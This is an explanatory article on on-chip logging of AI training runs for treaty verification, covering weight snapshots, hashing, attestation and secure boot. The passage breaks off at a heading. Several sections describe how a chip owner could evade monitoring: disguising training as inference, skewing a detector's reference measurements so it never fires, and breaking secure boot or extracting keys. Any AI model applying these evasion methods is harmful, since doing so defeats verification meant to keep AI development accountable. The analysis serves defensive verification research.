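# On-chip logging of AI training for later audit

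## What a training log is meant to prove

On-chip logging of AI training is a proposed way to find out what the owner of a large stock of AI chips has trained on them. Each chip would occasionally record a short fingerprint of the part of the neural network in its memory. The owner would later have to explain every fingerprint by fully describing the training run it came from, and inspectors would test whether that description is true.

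Training logs are needed because one data centre looks much like another from outside. A satellite can find the building and a power meter can show roughly how heavily its hardware is being used, but neither shows which model is inside. Shavit (2023) observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. That paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out the design that most later proposals start from. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind presented in 2022.)

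### Training across many chips

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training usually starts with random weights. The chips run a batch of examples through the network, measure how wrong the outputs are, and calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error. These directions of change are the gradient. The chips then adjust all the weights accordingly, which completes one gradient step. A large run takes thousands or millions of steps. Most training programs also keep an optimizer state, typically running averages of recent gradients, which is used to set the size of the next adjustment. Resuming an interrupted run requires both the weights and the optimizer state, so the trainer regularly saves them in a checkpoint.

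Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, treats a training step as a function T that takes the current weights and a batch of data and returns new weights. A run is a chain of these steps: w₁ = T(w₀, B₀), w₂ = T(w₁, B₁), and so on until the model is finished. In principle, anyone who knows the starting weights, the settings and the order of the data can compute all the later weights. But *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that in practice chips add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, and that over millions of steps the differences grow until two runs of the same procedure end with different weights. A checker therefore can't expect identical weights from repeating a run.

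The weights of a large model do not fit into one chip's memory, so the trainer splits them into shards and puts one on each chip. Even a single shard holds millions or billions of numbers. Every gradient step updates the shards, so each chip always holds an up-to-date piece of the run's result, and the whole proposal relies on this.

People measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it takes. By Shavit's figures, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which ten NVIDIA H100 chips could do in a year at full speed. Finishing a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year would take about 314 of these chips. Real runs never reach full speed, so they would need more chips than this.

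### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and the same file always gives the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. In practice, no one can find two files that give the same string, or recover a file from its string.

A laboratory can prove next year that it settled on a certain list of training data today, without showing anyone the list yet, by publishing the list's hash now. The published hash is called a commitment. When the laboratory hands over the list a year later, anyone can hash it and check that the two hashes match, which shows that the list has not changed. An outsider could also hash guesses until one matches, so the laboratory should append random digits to short or predictable files before hashing them. A shard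 of a million trained weights doesn't need the extra digits because it is far too hard to guess.

A digital signature shows who signed a hash, which the hash alone cannot show. The signer uses a secret number, called the private key, to compute a signature for the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this signer signed this hash. If each chip has its own private key, it can sign its own log entries.

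Committing to a training record and signing it prevent a laboratory from changing its account later, but they don't make the account true. A laboratory can commit to and sign an invented record as easily as a real one.

### Who checks whom

Researchers call the party that owns the chips the Prover and the party that checks the owner the Verifier. For Shavit, the Prover is either a company checked by its own government's regulator or a state checked by a rival state or an international inspectorate. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, adds that some agreements would have a state be both, proving its own compliance while checking its rival's.

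The Prover in these designs is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. Cankaya takes the concept from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya writes that deterrence requires the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught to exceed the expected gain. If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain from a secret run, any detection chance above 10 percent is enough. Spot checks become worthwhile under this assumption because inspectors need to catch a cheating Prover only once.

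The argument depends heavily on this assumption, and Cankaya also describes how it can fail. A hash mismatch may point to cheating, but it can also come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory or a bug in the checking software. If the Prover can plausibly blame a malfunction, getting caught has milder consequences and deterrence weakens. If the Verifier treats every bug as a treaty violation, false alarms cause the agreement to collapse. Someone would have to measure the ordinary error rate before the system went live, and both sides would have to agree on what happens after a mismatch.

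The Prover may also distrust the Verifier. In Cankaya's worst case, the Verifier is a hostile state that wants to steal the Prover's weights, code and data. The Verifier therefore keeps only hashes of the files, and the Prover keeps the files themselves until they are needed for a check that both sides trust not to leak them.

### The rules a log could support

A log entry on its own reveals nothing about a model. The information comes from the training transcript that the Prover has to produce to explain the entry, meaning the code, settings, random seed, ordered data and checkpoints of the run. Shavit lists what a Verifier could establish from a transcript once it knows the transcript is genuine:

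- the total compute of the run;
- properties of the training data, such as whether a language model's text included code for cyberattacks;
- training settings, such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning (training by reward);
- the finished model's scores on agreed tests of capability, including tests that first fine-tune it for a task.

Rules can combine these. In one of the paper's examples, a model that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code may not be trained beyond a set score on a given test. Governments could use such findings to require reports, prior approval, or added safety measures that a developer would otherwise skip because of the cost.

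How much detail a Verifier needs is in dispute. Much existing regulation is based only on total compute, which a simple counter on the chip might supply. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews the reasons to distrust that number. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, and a developer can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and pass its abilities to a smaller one below the threshold. Cankaya goes further and expects that such totals will not suffice against covert development. If that is right, a log that requires the Prover to reveal the whole transcript is much more useful than a counter, though the Prover must also expose far more information.

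### Auditing afterwards or blocking in advance

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposed international agreements. Four would require an authority's approval before training starts. Four include some cryptographic proof of training, which catches false declarations afterwards, and three include re-running declared workloads. Two include both approval and proof.

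Blocking a training run in advance requires a control on the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a Verifier approves each workload and the chip works only with a valid signature. Someone has to judge the code before it runs, which may require deep access to the Prover's algorithms. Whoever issues the signatures can also withhold them, so states that import their chips have a reason to refuse this control. A log lets the Prover run any workload without prior approval, but the Prover must account for it later.

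Because the log is audited later, inspectors may find a forbidden training run only after it has ended, too late to prevent the violation. By then, as Shavit concedes, the model's owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, which the log does not cover. Part of the remedy is to set the detection threshold at a fraction of the size that matters and to inspect on a rolling basis, so that inspectors can find a long run while it is still going. Beyond that, the method relies on deterrence, and therefore on the covert adversary's fear of exposure.

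### From the trainer's own records to the chip's

The cryptographic part of the idea is older than the arms-control part. Berghoff, at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, wanted to catch "poisoning", where an attacker slips doctored examples into the training data. The trainer would put its settings, checkpoints and data order into a hash tree, which combines hashes repeatedly until a single root hash remains, and sign the root. A checker could later pick some stretches between checkpoints, ask for the data, and recompute only those. Sampling reduces the computation needed but can miss falsified stretches. If the checker draws 50 of 2,500 stretches, a trainer that has falsified five escapes about nine times in ten. The trainer could also hide a lot of extra training in one stretch by understating how many steps it contained. In proof of learning, a similar method from 2021,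 the trainer provides checkpoints as evidence of its work and a checker re-runs part of the training.

Records like these come from the trainer alone. They can support the claim that a declared run took place. They cannot show that nothing else ran on the chips next door, and for an arms-control agreement that is the claim that counts. Shavit set out to prove that a forbidden run did not happen, partly by proving which runs did, and the new element was to have the chips themselves write part of the record. The argument has four links:

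1. **Known chips.** The Verifier tracks data-centre chips from the few factories that make them, so that a large run has to use chips it knows about.
2. **Random snapshots.** At unpredictable moments each chip captures its weight shard and logs the hash, which leaves the Prover no chance to swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
3. **Matching transcripts.** For every logged hash the Prover must supply the transcript of the run that produced it, at first also in hashed form. A joint procedure then tests whether the transcript is authentic and whether the run kept the rules.
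4. **Sampled inspection.** Inspectors physically examine a random selection of chips, confirm their serial numbers, read their logs and look for tampering. They do not need every chip, only at least one from each large run.

The third link relies on the improbability of any particular shard. Even with each weight rounded to a single bit, a shard could take far more than 2 to the power of a million values, and the one in the log is nearly determined by a particular seed, group of settings and sequence of data. Shavit says only that it is plausible that a Prover would find it very hard to construct a second legitimate transcript leading to the same shard. A Prover that refuses to take part at any link reveals that it has something to hide, like a company that won't open its books to an auditor.

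Each link depends on the others, so the logs prove little if the Prover owns chips no one has counted or if a forged transcript passes, even if every other link holds. The 2023 paper presents a high-level design with a list of open problems, and says that its guarantees will have to be weakened if some of those problems can't be solved.

### Where things stand in late 2026

In an April 2026 survey, Ansari found that regulation in the European Union, the United States and Britain relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US order required reports on large training runs until the government revoked it in January 2025, and Britain tests models by voluntary arrangement. None of the three had an independent technical means of checking the figures, such as logs written by chips.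 In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) present their work as preparation for potential international agreements.

Ansari also rates proof of training, the category that includes Shavit's snapshot firmware, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Scher and Thiergart had earlier rated the parts of such a system separately and estimated how long each would take to design and implement.

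| Part of the system | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | High | under 1 year |
| On-chip weight logging | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Proof that a transcript produced the logged shards | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Partial re-running of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust for the checks | Medium | 1–6 years |

"Medium" means that some invention is still needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and their confidence low. That kind of will hasn't appeared in the two years since the report, so the estimated development time has hardly begun, and the lack of a prototype doesn't refute the estimates. Ansari estimates that the hardware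 mechanisms a treaty would need most would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then about four more years to be in enough of the world's chips.

The closest working systems run in software. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) certifies training runs with quick behavioural fingerprints and occasional replays, and tests the method on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a trial platform that hashes and signs the inputs and outputs of training jobs. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for scientific work, the researcher commits the checkpoints from each pass over the data as a single root hash. These systems show that the bookkeeping is practical at modest scale, but none has the record kept by chip firmware that a hostile owner can't control.

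Some researchers have meanwhile turned to methods that work outside the chip. Cankaya would rather fit existing data centres with network taps that hash the traffic, since new AI hardware takes years to arrive and no one knows how to prove that an advanced chip is free of hidden backdoors. The operator would still commit to a record now and answer challenges about it later. Cankaya and colleagues have specified such a device for a data centre's outside connections, and expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead measures the electric current feeding a real NVIDIA H200 chip, including cases where training is hidden inside declared work for users.

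## How a chip records a snapshot of the weights

In Shavit's design, the recording is a job for the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs beneath the owner's own programs.

### The steps of one snapshot

Shavit describes a short routine:

1. At every clock cycle, of which a chip completes more than a billion a second, there is a tiny chance that the firmware raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the chip drop its current work.
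2. The chip freezes, so the weights can't change while the firmware reads them.
3. The firmware sends a copy of the weight shard to the host CPU, the ordinary processor that manages the chip. The CPU saves the copy in long-term storage that the Prover controls.
4. The firmware computes a hash of the same stretch of memory, using a hash function that both sides have agreed on.
5. The firmware puts the hash where the Prover can't change it, and the chip goes back to work.

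Months later, an inspector who finds the hash can ask the Prover for the copy of the shard it was computed from. The copy can safely pass through the Prover's own computers and disks, because the hash would expose any change. The Prover has to keep the copy, because repeating the run would not reproduce it exactly. A Prover that loses it can't account for that log entry, even if the run broke no rules.

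The firmware must be able to interrupt the chip, read its memory and use its main processor to keep the overhead of hashing low. If a chip lacks the necessary security features, Shavit suggests permanently pairing it with a host CPU that has them and letting the CPU direct the logging.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) review other components that could read the GPU's memory in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, some of which form a system processor with access to all of the GPU's memory. Their readings are hard to tamper with because the cores are on the chip itself, but reprogramming them requires the manufacturer's help. A network card can also read the memory, and a Verifier could have it replaced with a trusted model. However, readings from an add-on device may pass through several components that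 a skilled owner could manipulate. When the paper was written, NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode, which shields a job's data from outsiders, also blocked third-party devices from reading the memory directly.

### Why the moment must be unpredictable

A Prover that knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in the weights of a harmless model, and it wouldn't need much warning. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and Petrie and Aarne put its connection to the wider network at 128 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the chip can empty its whole memory in under a second.

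The chance of a snapshot is the same at every clock cycle, so one is just as likely in the next hour whether the last came a minute ago or a month ago. If the chip instead picked one random moment each day, the Prover could train without risk of a snapshot from that moment until midnight. In the paper's examples, Shavit assumes that each chip records one snapshot every ten days on average. The rate depends on how many chips the inspectors plan to examine.

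The random numbers must also come from a source that the Prover can neither read nor influence, because anyone who can predict them knows when snapshots will be taken. Petrie and Aarne therefore include a secure random number generator among the parts that a monitoring processor needs.

Shavit also considers having a central server, trusted by the Verifier, choose when the chip records a snapshot. This could reduce the number of snapshots. But the server's command would reach the chip through the Prover's network, and the Prover could delay it by the second or so that a swap takes. Shavit leaves that problem open.

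### What one shard can identify

One shard can identify a whole training run, even though the Verifier doesn't know the values of the other shards or how many there are. All parts of the network produce the output together, so the correction to each weight during training depends on the rest of the network. The shard on one chip therefore reflects the weights on the other chips. Shavit compares the shard to a checksum, a short value computed from a long record and used to check whether the record is intact.

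Some snapshots are less useful for identifying a training run. One taken before the first gradient step reflects only the random starting weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can also create this problem. It reduces the computing resources needed to adapt a finished model by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. A snapshot of the frozen weights alone would match the original model and contain no trace of the new training, so the firmware must also capture the additional weights.

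### Where the hash and the copy are kept

Shavit suggests two places to store the hash. The first is on the chip, in memory that keeps its contents without power and that only the firmware can write to. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so storing one for a snapshot every ten days uses only about 1.2 kilobytes a year. This option suits a secure data centre with no outside connection, but the Verifier learns nothing until someone reads the chip.

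The alternative is a server that the Verifier trusts. The chip signs the hash with its private key, sends it to the server, and stays frozen until the server acknowledges receipt. This wait prevents the Prover from cutting the connection and training on with no record. But it also means that a network fault stops the chip, and the other chips in the same run may have to wait too. Whoever runs the server could also halt a rival's training by not replying. States are wary of chips that need approval signatures because those chips create the same power.

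*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests intermediate arrangements for a related kind of record, the certificates that chips sign for work they have done. A chip could track the number of certificates with a counter that can only go up, for instance by burning tiny fuses. The certificates could then be stored elsewhere, and the Verifier would notice if any were missing. Or a chip could keep running after it sends a certificate and lose some functions only if no confirmation arrives within the expected time.

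The Prover stores the full shards and the Verifier keeps only their hashes, which keeps the model private but makes the Prover responsible for preserving the evidence. If the Verifier kept the shards itself, it would never have to rely on the Prover's storage, but it would get a piece of the Prover's model with each snapshot, and most of the model with snapshots from enough chips. Few developers would accept that, and a rival state would be even less likely to.

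Petrie and Aarne mention two other ways to limit exposure. The logs could stay in the data centre unless an incident gives reason to read them, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Or regulators could receive them after a set delay, once their secrets have lost some value. Either approach would weaken the rolling inspections that might catch a forbidden run while it is still going.

### Finding the weights in memory

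Besides the weights, a chip's memory holds gradients, optimizer state, training examples and activations (the intermediate results of passing an example through the network). Training programs arrange this data in different ways, so the firmware has to find out which addresses hold the weights.

The firmware can't rely on the Prover to declare which region of memory holds the weights. A cheating Prover could leave a permitted model's weights in one region, declare that region, and train a forbidden model in another. The decoy would require only some spare memory.

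Shavit first proposes logging extra information so that inspectors can later determine where the weights were stored. The firmware records the memory region that supposedly holds the weights, together with the compiled code running on the chip. At the audit, the Prover supplies its source code. Inspectors check that it matches the logged code and use it to work out where the program really put the weights. The Prover may not want a rival to see its source code, so the check would probably need a confidential procedure like the one for training transcripts.

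Standard memory layouts would make that analysis easier. Many developers write their training programs with PyTorch, a software library that generates code for the chip. Shavit suggests modifying such libraries so that inspectors can more easily check how they allocate memory. *DataGuard* (2026), a design for accelerators that train on private data, builds the layout into the hardware. It divides the memory into five segments and reserves one for the model's weights and the gradients, after noise has been added to protect the data. The design was not meant to expose a dishonest owner. A Prover could still try to keep a second set of weights in the segment for intermediate results, so someone would have to check the code as well.

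The third proposal is to fix the location of the weights before the program runs. A server that the Verifier trusts would check that the chip-level code stores the weights in a particular memory region, then sign the code. The firmware would refuse to run unsigned code, much as an iPhone runs only signed apps. The firmware could then reliably find the weights when taking a snapshot, but the Prover would again need permission to run its programs, a requirement that logging was supposed to avoid.

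In Baker and colleagues' approach, the Prover states when it loads a job whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model) and where the weights and data will be. System software then automatically checks this statement against the code and the way data moves. In training, for example, the weights take part in the operations through which chips pool their results, and they are the main thing to leave the cluster at the end. However, a Prover can disguise weights, for instance by storing them scrambled and unscrambling them only for each calculation. Baker and colleagues list finding disguised weights as an unsolved research problem.

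The firmware could also hash the entire memory, which is closer to what Petrie and Aarne describe. Nobody would then have to identify the weights correctly at the moment of capture, and a decoy region would be pointless because the snapshot would include the real weights too. However, the Prover would have to store 80 gigabytes or more per snapshot and account for everything in it, and inspectors would still need the code to make sense of scrambled weights. Even so, capturing everything looks like the safer choice against a determined cheater.

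### What a snapshot contains in a large run

Shavit describes the simple case in which each chip holds one continuous piece of the model. But developers split large models across chips in several ways, and the method determines what each chip's snapshot contains.

| Method | How it divides the work | What one chip's snapshot contains |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each chip has the whole model and trains on different examples | The whole model, identical to the copies on other chips |
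| Tensor parallelism | Several chips share each large table of weights | A slice of every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each chip handles a few consecutive layers | A few complete layers |
| Expert parallelism | Each chip holds some of the "experts", parts of the network that process only some of the input | A few experts, usually with a copy or slice of the shared layers |
| Full sharding | Each chip stores a fraction of every layer and borrows the rest when needed | Its own fraction, plus any layer it has borrowed at that moment |

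Large runs mix these methods. With both tensor and pipeline parallelism, for example, a chip holds slices of a few layers. A slice may not be one continuous piece of the finished model's file, so the training transcript has to record which weights were on which chip. Otherwise the Verifier couldn't tell where in the declared model to look for the logged values.

Suppose a trainer uses full sharding to spread a model with 70 billion weights and 80 equal layers over 1,024 chips. Each chip permanently stores about 68 million weights, which take up 137 megabytes at two bytes each, less than 0.2 percent of an H100's memory. To compute a layer, the chip collects all 875 million of that layer's weights from the other chips, then discards them. A snapshot may therefore contain a temporary copy of a layer that is almost 13 times the size of the chip's own shard. Either one has more than enough values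 to identify the run, but the log must record which one the firmware hashed.

To save time and memory, trainers often calculate with a rounded copy of the weights that uses 16 or even 8 bits per number, and keep a more precise 32-bit copy for the updates. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, a change of less than about 0.2 percent of a weight's value can be lost in rounding, so most of the rounded copy may stay the same across two successive gradient steps. The rounded copy is still good enough to identify the run, but the precise copy is better for identifying the step. Some trainers keep the precise copy in the host CPU's memory, where firmware that reads only the chip's own memory can't access it.

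A snapshot can also fall in the middle of an update, when the chip has changed some of its weights but not others. Such a snapshot matches neither the step before nor the step after. This should be uncommon, because the update is a short part of each step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, saw the update as a brief dip in a GPU's current draw. Waiting for the training program to signal the end of a step would avoid mixed snapshots, but the Prover's own code would then control when the snapshot is taken. It seems better to accept a few mixed snapshots and check each weight against both neighbouring steps.

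### Chips that are not training

The same chips also run finished models for users (inference) and do scientific computing such as climate simulations. Inference is easier to explain because a finished model's weights don't change, so the Prover can account for a long series of snapshots by declaring a single model. Chips that generate practice answers for reinforcement learning also appear to be doing inference, but their weights change whenever the trainer sends them a new version, which changes the hashes.

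A climate simulation has no neural network weights to log. If the firmware finds no weights, it has to determine whether the chip is running a simulation or a disguised training run. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell the two apart in 2023. Researchers have since tried to recognise training from physical measurements, which reveal little about the model.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine readings built into NVIDIA GPUs, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the runs that were not training. At that rate, a Verifier monitoring 100,000 chips that were not training would have about 3,000 false alarms to investigate. Rahman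 and Tajdari then disguised training using 20 families of methods, such as mixing it with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and tested the classifier on disguises it had not seen. Its accuracy on the hardest ones fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

Those results also assume special hardware that stops the owner from falsifying the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under the operator's control normally reads these counters, so an operator could replay the readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) likewise notes that no reading is guaranteed to be genuine if the owner can alter the firmware of both the host and the GPU.

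A probe outside the chip avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the power supply of an NVIDIA H200 and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. Of the four disguises they tried, the hardest to detect was short bursts of LoRA training between stretches of inference, which evaded the classifier in 12 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule to check for the dip during updates raised detection to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

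*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* took the opposite approach and built a detector from measurements of the declared work alone. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds. But the operator can make it miss training by running some while the Verifier records the reference measurements. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one hidden run to zero, and nothing alerted the Verifier to the failure. Both probe experiments used a single GPU model. They show that an external sensor could support a log, but they don't provide a firmware test that works against a hostile owner.

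Logging can work without such a test. Shavit suggests that all chips could occasionally save their memory and code, and inspectors could decide afterwards which snapshots came from training. Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover either move some scientific work to ordinary processors or let the Verifier re-run parts of a simulation between saved states. Each kind of program might need its own procedure.

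Until someone finds a reliable method, Shavit accepts that some chips must be exempt from the logging firmware. Exemptions would also help schools and small research groups, for whom compliance could cost too much. The Verifier can then guarantee only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the Prover allows it to monitor, though it can press the Prover to add more chips over time.

Even a small exemption allows a large training run. If a Prover owns 100,000 H100s and exempts 1 percent, 1,000 chips are unmonitored. By Shavit's figures, those chips could reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a year, even at a third of full speed.

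Limiting the connections between exempt chips would make them less useful for training. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones, which could deliver a model's text output but would be too slow to exchange gradients. The Verifier would have to confirm that the chips were wired this way, a problem Shavit does not address. Scher and Thiergart also warn that better distributed training methods could let several separate sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry out a large run together. As those methods improve, a Verifier can safely exempt fewer chips.

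## What stops an owner from falsifying the log

The Prover controls the building, the network and the chips, so it could interfere with the log in many ways. It could install firmware that never takes a snapshot, or copy a chip's private key and use it to sign invented entries. Shavit's design relies on security features that many data-centre chips already have, and on inspectors who look for signs of tampering with those features.

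### From the chip's key to a signed entry

Each chip needs a private key that even its owner can't read. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) studies how NVIDIA does this on the H100. NVIDIA burns a unique key into fuses during manufacture, and only one small security processor on the chip can read it. NVIDIA also certifies the matching public key, so outsiders can recognise a genuine chip.

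A Prover that extracted the key could sign log entries on any computer. Scher and Thiergart describe the same danger for chips that report their own location. But every chip has a different key, so extracting one key would let the Prover falsify only that chip's entries.

The key doesn't prevent falsification if the Prover can run its own firmware on a genuine chip and have that firmware sign false entries. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. Whenever the chip starts, its root of trust, a part that no one can alter after manufacture, checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before letting it run. On the H100, a security processor starts first. It receives two firmware files from the driver on the host computer, checks NVIDIA's signature on both, and launches them on the processor that manages the GPU. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and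 Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

A signature shows who produced the firmware but not what it does. Shavit's scheme therefore depends on chipmakers signing only firmware that includes the logging routine. NVIDIA has used a similar mechanism commercially to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. However, a chipmaker could also sign a version with a hidden way to turn logging off. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties might cancel the chipmaker's key and let the Verifier approve firmware instead. The Prover would then need approval from the Verifier, its rival, for every update.

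The Prover could also install old firmware that doesn't log anything, since chipmakers have signed years of such versions and those signatures are still valid. The chip must therefore store the oldest version number it may accept, for instance by burning a fuse with each important update, and reject anything older. The Prover could still postpone the update until just before an inspection, so Shavit proposes having each chip prove remotely, at an earlier date, that it is already running the new firmware.

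This kind of proof is called attestation. It typically works as follows:

1. The Verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the Prover can't replay an old answer.
2. The chip combines this number with hashes of its firmware and security settings, which it computed while starting up, and signs the result.
3. The Verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and confirms that the manufacturer hasn't revoked it.
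4. The Verifier compares the hashes with the ones the manufacturer has published for approved firmware.

An attestation report describes the chip at one moment, but the log covers months. To cover the whole period, the chip can derive its log-signing key from the hash of its firmware. If someone changes the firmware, the chip derives a different key, and the Verifier rejects signatures made with it. This does not rule out bugs in the approved firmware.

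The Verifier also has to rely on hardware it can't examine. Gu and colleagues found that most of NVIDIA's system was closed, and had to infer what its security processors do from patents and from messages between the driver and the chip. OpenTitan and Caliptra, by contrast, are roots of trust with published designs. OpenTitan began as a design for a separate security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together, is a block that chipmakers can build into a larger processor.

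Both parties could search a published design for flaws, but they would still have to confirm that the factory built that design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary might alter the silicon or swap in a different piece inside the package.

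### What data-centre chips provide in 2026

Many of these features are now standard. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have used authenticated firmware since the Volta generation of 2017. The Turing and Ampere generations added a way to revoke firmware and defences against attackers who cause faults in the chip. Hopper, the generation of the H100, added an on-chip root of trust and attestation of the boot process.

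NVIDIA uses these features for confidential computing, which protects a customer's model and data from the cloud company that runs the server. The CPU sets up a virtual machine whose memory the cloud company can't read, and the GPU joins this protected area after an attestation check. Baker and colleagues also list Huawei, Google and Graphcore among the chip designers that have built or announced versions of confidential computing.

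Early versions protected one GPU at a time, which is of little use for large-scale training. Later systems protect groups:

| NVIDIA system | Largest protected group | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside the protected area |

In Hopper's group mode, NVIDIA left the links between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance, though attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the newer arrangement, in which a remote party receives separate signed reports from the Intel CPU and the GPU, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed.

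NVIDIA advertises confidential computing at up to 98 percent of the speed of an unprotected system, and promises that its Vera Rubin racks will perform nearly as well with encryption as without it. These racks are moving into full production, but attesting a rack is harder than attesting a single chip. NVIDIA's talk at the CC Summit (2026) described the challenge of checking dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system.

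More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these technologies at a workshop in May 2026. The workshop's report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), judged confidential computing typically unsuitable for large-scale training, or for running the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. Protection that covers a whole rack eases the memory limit, but a training run on 10,000 GPUs would still span about 139 racks.

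A more basic problem for logging is that confidential computing protects the chip's user. Gu and colleagues note that the customer's virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. Under an AI agreement, the Prover would be that customer and would usually operate the server too. The Prover could also turn confidential computing off, because the setting is stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and a change takes effect at the next reset. A Verifier could use the same keys, signed firmware and attestation, but would need new firmware that records weights and that the Prover can't turn off.

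### Why a state could still get round them

NVIDIA designs its protections for a less determined attacker than a state. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the protections cover simple physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the wiring between the CPU and the GPU, but not sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues give an example of an excluded attack, which is opening the chip's package and probing the connections inside. This is difficult and likely to destroy the chip, which would deter a thief who wants the data on one particular GPU.

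A state can afford to ruin chips while it learns how to carry out the attack. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 per H100, so destroying 1,000 of them would cost $30 million, or 1 percent of the price of 100,000 chips. But the state would then have to repeat the attack on every chip in its secret run, because each has its own key. For a run on thousands of chips, this would take a great deal of skilled work and leave thousands of damaged chips.

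A flaw in the firmware or in secure boot would be worse for the Verifier, because the Prover might exploit it on every chip without opening any of them. Baker and colleagues give several reasons to expect such flaws. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high security certification. Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA have had failures in secure boot. For 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

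Some products have become much harder to break. iPhone owners commonly bypassed secure boot in the early to mid-2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone several years without an update. It is uncertain whether AI chips will improve as much. Security measures often reduce performance or delay a release, and Baker and colleagues report that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. They also criticise NVIDIA's GPUs for having no region dedicated to security. This criticism may be partly out of date, since Gu and colleagues describe a processor on the H100 that NVIDIA designed specifically for confidential computing.

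Gu and colleagues also consider the system's complexity a weakness. To stay compatible with existing software, NVIDIA moves data between the CPU and the GPU along several paths, each with its own protection, which gives an attacker more places to look for flaws. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA. Their experiments used one H100 at a time, so they don't show how well the newer group modes resist attack.

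The supply chain adds more parties to trust. In the 2025 version of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the secure boot process depends partly on a separate controller made by another company, Microchip. The problem is greater if the Prover controls the chipmaker. The United States would have little reason to trust an attestation from a Chinese-designed chip in a Chinese data centre, and China could distrust American chips for the same reason. The AViD report concludes that attestations from inside an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state.

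### Detecting tampering instead of preventing it

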